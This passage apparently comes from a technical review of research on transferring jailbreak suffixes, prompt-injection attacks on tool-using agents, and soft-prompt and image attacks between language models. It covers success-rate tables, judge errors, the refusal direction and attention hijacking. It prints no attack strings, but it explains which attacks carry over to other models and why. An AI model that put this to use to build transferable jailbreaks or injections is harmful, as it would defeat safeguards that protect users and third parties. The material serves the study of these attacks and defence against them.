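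Other fine-tuned models showed the same weakness, and suffixes optimised on other models transferred to them more easily. For each target, Meade and colleagues looked for the best transfer from 21 sets of source models. They found almost no transfer to Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-beta, but a lot to fine-tuned models such as Koala-7B.

One possible reason is that fine-tuning shows a model only good responses, so it learns that a harmful request usually leads to an apology. A strange string may be enough to break that association. Preference optimisation also lowers the probability of bad responses, and in RLHF those responses come from the model itself. This could make compliance unlikely in a wider range of situations. The experiments don't test this explanation, but the next section covers research that looks more closely at the activations behind refusal.

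The type of training is also unlikely to fully explain why some models resisted transfer better than others. The preference-trained models came from different developers, who may have used far more safety data than the researchers had for their fine-tuned models. OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted many transferred suffixes without preference optimisation. GPT-3.5 had been through RLHF, yet it was the easiest closed model to attack in the original study. If Vicuna was close to a copy of GPT-3.5, that similarity may have mattered more than the type of safety training.

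### Tests on newer models

In most later experiments, transfer depended heavily on the target model. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) optimised attacks on each of five chat models with about seven billion parameters, then tested them on the other four. GPT-4 judged the responses to 100 harmful requests. The table, calculated from the published matrix, gives the success rates for ordinary suffixes with one test per request. The rows show the source models.

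| Source | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 11% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 | 19% | 45% | 34% | 0% | 15% |
| Mistral | 11% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 19% |
| Llama 2 | 20% | 4% | 44% | 40% | 24% |
| Vicuna | 10% | 1% | 34% | 0% | 91% |

No suffix optimised on another model worked on Llama 2, and almost none worked on Qwen2.5, while Mistral complied with between 33% and 44% of requests whichever model the suffix came from. The similar rates across four sources could mean that Mistral was easy to attack with almost any odd text, or that it would have answered many of the requests without a suffix. Eddoubi and colleagues don't report success rates for requests without a suffix, so we can't calculate how much the suffixes added.

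The Llama 2 suffixes transferred at least as well as the others to nearly every target. This differs from the earlier finding that suffixes from preference-trained models failed on other models. Here the suffixes found by searching on Llama 2 worked on 40% of requests to Llama 2 itself, so there was a working attack to transfer.

The paper's headline success rates are higher because they count an attack as successful if either of two versions works. On Vicuna, this raises the rates for suffixes optimised on other models from 15–25% to 52–73%, so most of the apparent transfer to Vicuna depends on trying a second version.

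Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, avoided the problem of weak source attacks by transferring only those that had worked on the source model at least some of the time. They studied a different kind of attack, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document that a model with access to tools such as email will read. The attacker surrounds the instruction with optimised text, and the attack succeeds if the model carries out the instruction.

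The source was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The researchers optimised some attacks for one task and others for a range of tasks.

| Target model | Attack for one task | Attack for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

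Transfer within the Qwen family was substantial, even to a model with nearly 60 times as many parameters. The attacks for many tasks did worse on the source model but better on every other Qwen model, perhaps because they relied less on details of a single case. Some of this success may not have needed optimised text, since a plain hidden instruction worked on Qwen3-4B about 25% of the time in one of the four settings tested and about 20% in another, though almost never in the other two.

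The attacks nearly always failed on models outside the family, partly because those models were hard to attack by any method. When Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5 write attacks and refine them against another copy of GPT-5, the attacks succeeded only 4.5% to 4.7% of the time, depending on the method. The rate also depends on how success is counted. The better method averaged 4.7%, but over repeated attempts it succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks.

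Transfer can also be poor between small open-weight models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes moved from Qwen to Llama 3.2 succeeded so rarely that its statistical analysis could not identify what affected transfer. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. A later section covers their consequences for attacks on closed models.

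### How the judge changes the result

Every success rate in a study of harmful requests depends on a judge. A judge can make two kinds of mistake: it can miss a harmful response, or it can count a harmless one as harmful. Recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The measured success rate is then

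measured rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. If a suffix works on 60% of requests to its source model, the measured success rate is 56%, which is close. If it works on only 1% of requests to the target, the measured rate is almost 6%. False positives therefore distort results most in transfer tests, where real successes are often rare. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a comparison of six automatic judges, reports false positive rates separately because they directly inflate the success rate.

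Checking for refusal phrases is especially prone to this error. A model that replies with nonsense, changes the subject or asks what the user meant has not used a refusal phrase, so the check counts the reply as a successful attack. Models often reply this way to garbled text. When Zou and colleagues joined several suffixes together, GPT-4 often asked for clarification instead of answering. Correcting these cases requires human judgement.

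In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) scored the same attacks in two ways to measure how much the choice of judge matters. The attacks were direct and did not involve transfer.

| Target model | No refusal phrase found | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% |

The phrase check added about 30 points on both models. Tan and colleagues couldn't use it on a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, because that model reasons before answering and rarely writes the expected phrases. GPT-4o counted only 4.0% of those attacks as successful. A list of phrases that suits one model may therefore be useless for another, which is a serious problem for studies that compare models.

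Language models can be unreliable judges of whether an attack succeeded. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automatic verdicts with human ones on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were harmless, so on this set it would overstate the success rate by about a sixth. Three general-purpose models wrongly flagged a similar number of responses or fewer, but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones, which would make an attack look weaker than it was. Adding one sentence of refusal before an unchanged harmful response also reversed their verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases.

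A judge's accuracy can also change between the source model and the target model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges checked on one model's responses become less reliable on another's because models write differently, and that unusual attacks can make this worse by producing distorted text. A drop in the measured success rate from source to target may therefore come partly from the judge. To rule this out, researchers would need people to label a sample of each model's responses.

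Hofer and colleagues didn't need a judge to measure success, because a program checked whether the model had actually sent the email or moved the money. They did use GPT-5-mini as a judge to guide the search for some attacks, and compared its verdicts with the program's checks. The judge flagged every real success, but only 52.3% of the attacks it flagged on Qwen3-4B and 29.4% of those on GPT-5 had worked. Its verdicts would have inflated the success rate by a factor of about 1.9 on Qwen3-4B and 3.4 on GPT-5. The judge scored the model's apparent intention after its first response, so it applied a looser standard than the program. Even so, the error was larger on the model that was harder to attack, as the formula above predicts.

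No program can check in the same way whether a piece of text is harmful, so studies of harmful requests still need a judge. The zeros that Meade and colleagues found can't come from false positives, but they could in principle come from a judge that misses harmful responses. Their judge, Llama-Guard, recorded many successes on Vicuna and other fine-tuned models, so it would have had to fail specifically on responses from Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-beta. That is possible, but it is much more likely that the suffixes did not work.

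## The refusal direction and which suffixes carry over

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) studied the activations of four open-weight chat models to find out why one suffix carries over to a new request or a new model while another fails. Their paper, *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, is the revised version of *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, cited above. They found that successful suffixes tend to be the ones that most reduce an internal signal linked to refusal. The evidence for this is strong when a suffix moves between requests on one model, but much weaker when it moves between models.

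### A direction that controls refusal

The signal was first described in detail by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They recorded the activations at the tokens of the chat template that follow the request, which mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The refusal direction v is the difference between two averages:

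v = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests

Each layer and each template token gives a different v. For each model, the researchers kept the one that strongly affected refusal but had little effect on anything else.

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. When they removed the part of the activations along v, the models complied with many harmful requests they would normally refuse. When they added v, the models refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore influences refusal and isn't merely correlated with it. It is less clear what the direction represents, and they acknowledge that it could stand for a concept such as "harm" or "danger".

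### Measuring requests and suffixes

Ball and colleagues optimised 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it had not been optimised for, a total of 990,000 combinations per model. A language model judged the responses, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its verdicts agreed with 98.65% of them. Even if all 27 disagreements were responses wrongly judged successful, they would make up only about 5% of the 557 successes in the sample.

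The study relates these outcomes to four quantities. Let a_i be a model's activations at the end of request i, and a_ij its activations when suffix j follows that request, both from the layer that supplied v.

- Refusal connectivity is how strongly the request activates refusal by itself: a_i · v.
- Push is how far the suffix lowers that activation: a_i · v − a_ij · v.
- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activations sideways, at right angles to v. If p(a) is the part of a that lies along v, the shift is the length of [a_ij − p(a_ij)] − [a_i − p(a_i)].
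- Semantic similarity is how close two requests are in meaning. If e_i and e_k are vectors that represent the two requests, it is the cosine of the angle between them: (e_i · e_k) / (|e_i| |e_k|).

Suppose activations had only two numbers and v was (1, 0). A request with activations (5, 2) would have a refusal connectivity of 5. If a suffix changed the activations to (1, 5), its push would be 5 − 1 = 4 and its sideways shift 5 − 2 = 3. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so there are thousands of ways to move sideways. The shift combines them into one number, so a change that helps an attack can have the same shift as one that garbles the request.

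### What predicted success on a single model

Each combination of request and suffix either succeeded or failed. To relate this outcome to the measurements, Ball and colleagues used logistic regression, which works with odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Their main model has this form:

log(odds) = b₀ + b₁ × connectivity + b₂ × push + b₃ × shift + interaction terms + request effect + suffix effect

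The interaction terms allow the influence of one quantity to depend on another, but most of them were small. The last two terms, which make this a mixed-effects regression, give each request and each suffix its own adjustment because the 990,000 results are not independent. Without these adjustments, the regression would treat an unusually easy request, which appears in 9,900 results, as thousands of separate pieces of evidence.

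The table shows the coefficients b₁ to b₃. The researchers rescaled each quantity so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect. The last column gives the share of variation in success that the measured quantities explain, not counting the adjustments for individual requests and suffixes.

| Model | Refusal connectivity | Push | Sideways shift | Variation explained |
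|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.29* | 3.05* | 0.29* | 69% |
| Vicuna-13B | −4.85* | 3.45* | −0.78* | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | −1.38* | 3.61* | −0.28* | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.18 | 1.06* | 0.53* | 19% |

Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the odds of success change. For push on Qwen, e^3.05 is about 21, so one extra standard deviation of push multiplies the odds by 21. The probability of success on Qwen rises by a smaller factor. According to the regression's other published values, a suffix and request that are average in every respect succeed there about 2.9% of the time, and one more standard deviation of push raises this to about 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same change multiplies the odds by 2.9 and raises the probability from 0.14% to only 0.41%.

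Push was the most consistent predictor, with a significant positive effect on all four models both in this regression and when tested alone. The sideways shift also predicted success on every model by itself, but its coefficient turned negative on Vicuna and Llama 2 once push was in the regression. A suffix that changes the activations a lot will probably move them both along v and sideways, so the shift may have predicted success by itself partly because it tends to accompany push.

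Refusal connectivity shows the opposite pattern. Tested alone, it mattered only on Vicuna, but tested alongside push, it had a significant negative effect on three models. This makes sense if success depends on how much refusal activation remains after the suffix, because a request that starts with more activation would need a larger push to reach the same level.

The large coefficient for Vicuna may partly reflect the model's ordinary behaviour rather than the transfer of suffixes. Vicuna answers some harmful requests without any suffix, and the total of 990,000 combinations implies that the regression included them. These requests should have low refusal connectivity, and they count as successes for any suffix that doesn't stop Vicuna from answering.

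Semantic similarity between two requests explained at most about 5% of the variance in how well a suffix optimised for one transferred to the other. Adding a measure of similarity to the main regression raised the variation explained by less than two percentage points on every model. A suffix's effect on refusal therefore seems to matter much more than whether the new request resembles the old one.

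### Cause or symptom of compliance

These are correlations, and push may predict success partly because it reflects an outcome already settled earlier in the computation. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think so. In three models with seven or eight billion parameters, activations at the last token of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the last token before the reply grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse.

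To separate the two signals, the researchers then gave models harmless requests and asked them whether each request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness signal changed the answer from no to yes, while adding the refusal signal generally left it at no. Suffix attacks lowered the refusal signal but often left the harmfulness signal in place. A classifier based on the harmfulness signal still flagged between 91% and 100% of the successful suffix attacks, depending on the model. A suffix can therefore make a model comply even when the model still represents the request as harmful.

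Many studies have found that, just before the reply, a model's activations on successful attacks resemble its activations on harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues point out that this resemblance "may simply stem from both being accepted by the model". The same could be true of push, since anything that leads a model to comply should also lower its refusal activation.

But Arditi and colleagues changed what models did by adding or removing the refusal direction, so it helps cause the outcome as well as reflecting it. Ball and colleagues also found support for their correlations when they altered the requests or the suffixes, though the effects were modest. Push is probably a late step that helps bring about compliance, and something earlier has to explain why a given suffix produces that push.

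### Between Llama 3.2 and Qwen

Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only one pair of models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen, with 9,900 combinations in each direction. This is one hundredth of the data behind each single-model result.

| | Llama 3.2 to Qwen | Qwen to Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.26* | −1.64 |
| Push | 1.34* | −0.99 |
| Sideways shift | 0.53* | 1.59 |
| Variation explained | 35% | 4% |

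Suffixes transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen show a similar pattern to Qwen's own suffixes. An increase of one standard deviation in push multiplies the odds of success by 3.8, a clear effect but smaller than the factor of 21 for suffixes optimised on Qwen. So few suffixes worked when transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 that no effect was significant, and the coefficients, including the negative one for push, are too uncertain to interpret.

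The description of the regression doesn't specify which model's activations were measured. The researchers compare the results for transfer to Qwen with their earlier results on Qwen, which suggests that they measured activations on Qwen, the target model. If so, they found that Llama 3.2's suffixes work on Qwen when they lower refusal activation in Qwen. This doesn't explain why a search that used only Llama 3.2 would find text with that effect on a different model.

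One way to investigate this would be to compare each suffix's push on the two models, a comparison Ball and colleagues don't report. Comparing the refusal directions directly would mean little because they belong to separate activation spaces, but push is a single number for each combination of request and suffix. If the suffixes with the most push on Llama 3.2 also had the most push on Qwen, this would suggest that the two models share some of what makes a suffix effective.

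Some evidence suggests the relationship could be weak. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) found that suffixes designed to move one model's activations away from refusal succeeded on at most 10% of requests to related Gemma and Llama models, and on 9% to 40% of requests to related Qwen models. By contrast, suffixes designed to make a model answer in German succeeded on 60% to 95% of requests to four of the five related models. Each test used only 20 to 22 requests and measured the related models' responses but not their activations.

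The difference between the two directions might also mean that models that are harder to attack make better sources. Ball and colleagues describe the result as transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one, and a suffix that can overcome strong safety training might well overcome weaker training too. But Qwen was also much easier to attack with its own suffixes than Llama 3.2 was with its own, so the same difference would appear if both models' suffixes were equally good and Qwen was simply an easier target.

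A fairer test would compare suffixes from several source models on the same target, as Eddoubi and colleagues did in their five-model matrix. Suffixes from Llama 2 transferred relatively well there, which gives the idea some support, provided that the search on the well-defended model finds a working suffix.

Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 both went through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, followed by further reinforcement learning, so a simple difference in the type of training can't explain the asymmetry either. The two models do differ in size, developer and training data, but a single pair isn't enough to tell which of these differences matters.

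### Attention to the suffix

A rival explanation is that the suffix reduces how much information about the harmful request reaches the end of the prompt, where the reply begins. Models move information between tokens through attention, which lets the activations at one token draw on those at earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and they can draw on different parts of the text. If the heads at the final tokens draw mostly on the suffix, they may pick up less information about the request.

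Arditi and colleagues found a case in which this account is consistent with the refusal account. They compared one successful suffix with random suffixes of the same length on a small Qwen model, using 128 harmful requests. The successful suffix lowered refusal activation to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes left it high. With the successful suffix, the eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction attended less to the request and more to the suffix, and their contribution to refusal fell sharply. The shift in attention could explain the drop in refusal activation, but the analysis covers only one suffix on one model.

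*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* tests the attention account on many more suffixes. The researchers took 1,000 successful attacks on a small Gemma model and blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens just before the reply. The attacks then consistently failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text had much less effect.

They also measured the suffix's share of the information that attention brought to the last of these tokens. Across 350 suffixes and 30 requests, this share in one of the later layers had a correlation of 0.55 with the number of requests a suffix worked on. The trend persisted when they looked only at attempts the model had refused. A strong suffix therefore dominates attention even when the attack fails, so this dominance can't simply be a by-product of compliance. The published results for push don't include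 a similar check.

The evidence includes an intervention as well as correlations. Weakening the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the final template tokens cut the success rate from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models, with little loss in general performance. The paper leaves open how the suffix's influence relates to the refusal direction. Both accounts could describe parts of the same process, in which the suffix crowds out the request and the refusal signal then falls. Checking this would require measuring attention and push for the same large set of suffixes.

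Like most of the evidence on push, these results concern transfer between requests on one model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, applied a similar idea to transfer between models. They removed parts of a prompt and measured how much this changed a model's prediction of the prompt's intent. In their worked example, a suffix optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat accounted for 63% of the total importance on that model, but only 35% on Llama-2-13B-Chat, where the attack failed. They conclude that the larger model could refocus on the harmful words.

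The numbers support only part of this conclusion. The request as a whole regained importance after the transfer, but its harmful words no longer stood out. On the larger model, the two most harmful words together had 58% of the importance without the suffix but only 26% with it, when each was about as important as "to" or "a". This measure therefore doesn't show that the larger model refused because it had recognised those words.

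Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, meaning that the search fitted the suffix too closely to the source model's parameters. As evidence, they report that swapping the two halves of the suffix reduced its importance on the source model from 63% to 40%. This shows that the suffix depended on the order of its tokens, but it doesn't establish that the suffix relied on anything unique to the source model, because ordinary sentences also depend on word order and still work on many models.

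## Why learned vectors fail to transfer where text succeeds

Soft prompts are an extreme case of fitting a prompt to one model, because training can adjust their vectors freely. They usually outperform text prompts on the model they were trained for but are almost useless on others.

Rakotonirina and colleagues compared the two kinds of prompt on the fact-recall task described earlier. When each of the 15 models used its own prompts, average accuracy was 43.39% with soft prompts, 32.62% with AutoPrompt's text and 22.00% with handwritten text. Soft prompts beat AutoPrompt on 13 of the 15. The gap was widest on GPT-2 XL, which scored 47.76% with soft prompts and 15.42% with AutoPrompt. Some of the advantage may come from guessing, since a soft prompt can also learn which answers are common.

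A model accepts only vectors the same length as its own embeddings, so the researchers could transfer soft prompts only among seven models whose embeddings have 768 numbers. The table shows how six of them performed with BERT-base's prompts, as text and as vectors.

| Target model | Handwritten prompts | BERT-base's text prompts | BERT-base's soft prompts | Own soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
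| DistilBERT | 6.75% | 15.75% | 11.89% | 46.41% |
| RoBERTa-base | 26.36% | 32.31% | 2.27% | 46.17% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 23.80% | 31.71% | 2.12% | 45.26% |
| GPT-2 | 7.23% | 4.70% | 0.01% | 40.57% |
| BART-base | 22.95% | 28.98% | 1.20% | 44.30% |
| T5-base | 24.35% | 29.26% | 4.17% | 42.08% |

BERT-base's text prompts averaged 23.8% on these models, better than the 18.6% for handwritten prompts. Its soft prompts averaged 3.6%.

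Of the 42 possible transfers among the seven models, 38 scored below 5%. The other four were between a model and its distilled version, a smaller model trained to imitate it. RoBERTa-base and DistilRoBERTa each kept about three-quarters of their gain over handwritten prompts when they used each other's soft prompts instead of their own. DistilBERT kept only 13% of its gain with BERT-base's soft prompts, and BERT-base did slightly worse with DistilBERT's soft prompts than with handwritten ones. Rakotonirina and colleagues think these four transfers did better because the distilled models probably began training with the larger models' embeddings.

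### Reading soft prompts as words

Replacing each vector in a soft prompt with the token whose embedding is nearest turns the prompt into text that any model can take as input. When Rakotonirina and colleagues did this with BERT-base's soft prompts, accuracy on BERT-base itself fell from 48.26% to 1.21%, so the prompts had lost their effect before being transferred to another model. The prompts for several relations shared the same nearest tokens. When training had started from real words, the nearest tokens were still those words.

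Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* that the words nearest to a soft prompt's vectors can misrepresent what the prompt does. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 large on five classification tasks, with a penalty for moving away from the embeddings of an unrelated text. One prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Across 62 unrelated texts, the penalty lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6% to 2.3%, depending on the task. Prompts whose nearest words correctly described the task did no better.

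A soft prompt's nearest tokens can be misleading because infinitely many vectors share the same nearest token, and the layers above can respond very differently to them. These experiments show only that misleading soft prompts exist, because the researchers searched for them deliberately and started each search at the unrelated text. But the BERT-base result shows that ordinary training can also produce vectors whose nearest words are useless.

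Translating a soft prompt into text with a trained model works better than replacing each vector with its nearest word. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a model to describe soft prompts in fluent English. When used as prompts, the descriptions kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance on average.

### Converting vectors for another model

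Su and colleagues kept the prompts as vectors and trained a small neural network, called a projector, to convert them from one model's embedding space to another's. They mainly tested it by converting prompts from RoBERTa-large to T5-XXL, a different type of model with over 30 times as many parameters.

One version of the projector learned to bring each converted prompt close to the prompt that T5-XXL had learned for the same task. It worked on its training task, but on almost all others it did no better than random vectors. Another version learned directly from how well T5-XXL performed the training task with the converted prompt. The table shows some of its results, with random vectors as the baseline for retained gains.

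| Projector's training task | Test task | Random vectors | Converted prompt | T5-XXL's own prompt | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop reviews | Film reviews | 49.0% | 89.3% | 97.4% | 83% |
| Laptop reviews | Sentence inference | 31.9% | 33.6% | 93.4% | 3% |
| Sentence inference | Sentence inference (other data) | 31.9% | 88.2% | 93.4% | 92% |
| Sentence inference | Film reviews | 49.0% | 48.8% | 97.4% | 0% |

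The projector worked only on tasks similar to its training task, so it had not learned a general translation between the two models. It may not have translated anything. Su and colleagues found that a soft prompt for one task often works on similar tasks with the same model. A projector could therefore do well on film reviews by producing a good T5-XXL prompt for reviews whatever its input. Giving the projector random vectors would test this.

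Very different vectors can apparently perform the same task, even within one model. The converted prompts that worked were not especially close to T5-XXL's native prompts. When the projector was trained on sentence inference, the average cosine similarity between converted and native prompts was 0.027 on similar tasks, where conversion worked, and 0.041 on different tasks, where it failed. The overlap between the neurons they activated was a slightly better indicator of success, at 57% on similar tasks and 53% on different ones.

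### Same function, different coordinates

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, gave a simple proof that changes to a network's input can transfer perfectly even when changes to its activations do not. Take a network that converts an input x into a vector of activations φ(x), then combines these into one output number using a readout vector w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

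Now build a second network by transforming the activations with an invertible matrix Q and adjusting the readout to compensate:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

The two matrices cancel, so both networks compute the same function:

w̃ · φ̃(x) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

If an attacker changes the input, the harm to both networks is identical, because they give the same output for every input.

Suppose the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the activations. The first network's output changes by w · δ, and the second's by w̃ · δ, which equals w · (Qδ). The two changes are equal for every δ only if wᵀQ = wᵀ, meaning that the transformation leaves the readout unchanged. For a particular δ, it is enough that w · (Qδ) = w · δ, but an arbitrary Q will rarely satisfy either condition.

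For example, let the first network have activations (3, 5) and readout (1, 0), so its output is 3. Swapping the two coordinates gives a second network with activations (5, 3) and readout (0, 1), which also outputs 3. Adding the vector (2, 0) to the first network's activations raises its output to 5. Adding the same vector to the second network's activations changes them to (7, 3), but its output is still 3.

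Gupta and colleagues also calculated how much of the effect survives when Q is a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The most damaging δ of a given size points in the same direction as w. Dividing its effect on the second network by its effect on the first gives the transfer ratio:

R = w · (Qw) / |w|² = cos θ

Here θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy. With H activations, R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length one. The H squared coordinates of such a vector add up to one, so each averages 1/H and a typical coordinate is small. The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is approximately:

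√(2 / (πH))

For H = 4,096, a common width for models with seven or eight billion parameters, this is about 1.2%. R is positive or negative with equal probability, so the small remaining effect is as likely to help the target as to harm it.

Under Gupta and colleagues' formula, making the network four times as wide only halves the average size of the harm. They describe the harm as falling exponentially with the number of dimensions, but this is true only of the chance of a large effect. At a width of 4,096, the chance that R exceeds 10% in either direction is less than three in a billion.

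### Soft-prompt attacks on language models

To test the idea on real networks, Gupta and colleagues began with ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Changes to the input images fooled the other classifiers about as often as they fooled the source classifier, or slightly less often. Changes to internal activations transferred much worse. Transfer was best at the earliest internal layer they tested, perhaps because the networks' activations had diverged less by that point.

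In one experiment, soft prompts were trained to make eight language models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families comply with harmful requests. The models were divided into three groups by embedding width, so each soft prompt could run on the other models in its group. GPT-4.1 Mini judged the responses. The soft prompts mostly failed to increase harmful output on other models. Training was unstable, and some prompts hardly worked on the model they were trained on, but prompts that worked well there also failed on other models.

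Gupta and colleagues based their comparison with text on GCG suffixes from the earlier study by Zou and colleagues, which used different models. This is not a controlled comparison, and later work found that suffixes often fail to transfer too. Rakotonirina and colleagues provide better evidence that text has an advantage, because they tested text and vectors with the same models and task.

Soft prompts did transfer when Gupta and colleagues used closely related models. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved four versions from each run, which gave 13 models including the original. Soft prompts from one version consistently worked on others, and many succeeded as often as they did on their source model.

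The researchers also compared the activations that pairs of models computed for the same texts. Average cosine similarity was above 0.9 for the Llama variants and below 0.05 for independently developed models. The proof would predict this, but the comparison doesn't isolate coordinates as the cause, because the variants also had similar weights and probably similar behaviour.

A cleaner test would change only the coordinates, by shuffling the order of a language model's embedding coordinates and rearranging its weights to match. The shuffled model would respond to text as before, apart from rounding errors, but a soft prompt from the original model should stop working. Gupta and colleagues mention random permutations of weights as a possible defence.

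### Text and image attacks on vision-language models

In many vision-language models, a connector converts the output of an image encoder into vectors that the language model receives alongside the text embeddings. An image therefore reaches the language model in much the same way as a soft prompt does.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024) tested more than 40 such models with images optimised to make a model answer harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus judged the responses. The images always worked on the model they were optimised on but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same language model or image encoder. Images optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight but still failed on the rest.

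Transfer between near-copies was better but uneven. When two models had the same starting values but one had extra training data, harmful responses on the target model rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the source model. Transfer also declined as a single model continued training. An image optimised after one pass through the training data produced harmful responses about 40% of the time after three passes, not far above the baseline of 30%.

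Images optimised on eight near-copies at once transferred strongly to almost all the others. The exception was a model with an additional training stage that updated only the connector, and no image transferred to it.

Gupta and colleagues tested text attacks, without images, on 16 models from the same collection. They optimised suffixes on two models at a time, and success rates on the other 14 ranged from 0% to 100%. Text therefore transferred better than images in this collection, though unreliably. However, the models contained only a few families of language model, and the suffixes seemed to transfer best within a family, so some of these successes may be closer to transfer between fine-tuned variants than between unrelated models.

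In another test, Gupta and colleagues skipped the connector and optimised the vectors it normally passes to the language model. These attacks did transfer to other models. The connector therefore seems to be a major obstacle, which would also explain why the extra connector training prevented transfer in the earlier study.

The proof doesn't directly explain why image attacks fail to transfer. An image is an input, and two models that computed the same function would respond identically to any change in its pixels. Gupta and colleagues treat images as changes to activations because the language model receives them in that form, but they treat pixel changes as input changes when testing image classifiers. The failed transfer shows that these vision-language models respond differently to unusual images. Differences between their connectors are a plausible cause, but this explanation is empirical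 and doesn't follow from the proof. Gupta and colleagues also cite studies in which other kinds of image attack did transfer, including images made for one specific request.

### Three senses of "shared"

The proof shows that text can transfer perfectly between networks with unrelated internal coordinates. Successful transfer of text therefore doesn't by itself show that two models have the same coordinates. Claims that models share something inside can mean at least three things:

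- **Same behaviour:** the models give the same outputs for the same inputs.
- **Same neighbourhoods:** inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other.
- **Same coordinates:** a given vector of activations means the same thing in both models.

The two networks in the proof behave identically whatever Q is. If Q is a rotation, it preserves the distances between inputs, so the networks have the same neighbourhoods but different coordinates. If Q stretches some directions and shrinks others, the neighbourhoods can change as well.

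A text prompt that works on two models is evidence that they behave similarly on that text. Deng and colleagues interpreted the transfer of gibberish as a sign of shared structure, but it would take further evidence to show that this structure extends to neighbourhoods or coordinates. The failure of a soft prompt is just as easy to overinterpret, because a rotation between two models' representations would break the prompt even if the models organised information in exactly the same way.

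The Llama experiment included separate measures of coordinates and neighbourhoods. Cosine similarity compares two models' activations for the same text, so it depends on their coordinates. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how each model relates different texts to each other. If the rows of A and B are the two models' activations for a set of texts, then:

CKA = Tr(KL) / √(Tr(KK) × Tr(LL)), where K = AAᵀ and L = BBᵀ

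K and L contain the dot products between the activations for different texts within each model, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change these dot products, so it doesn't change CKA. The fine-tuned Llama variants scored above 0.99. Independently developed models scored from about 0.4 to 0.99, even though their cosine similarities were all near zero. Some of these models may therefore place texts in similar positions relative to one another while using different coordinates. The highest scores could be misleading, because the published formula omits the usual step of subtracting each model's average activations, so a large component common to every text can raise the score.

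*Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) converts soft prompts from one model to another. It describes each vector by its cosine similarity to the embeddings of tokens that both models have, which serve as anchors. A vector might be close to "good", for example, and far from "river". The method then looks for a vector in the target model with the same similarities to the anchors. This can work if the anchors have similar relationships to each other in both models, even if their coordinates differ.

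### How far the proof applies to real models

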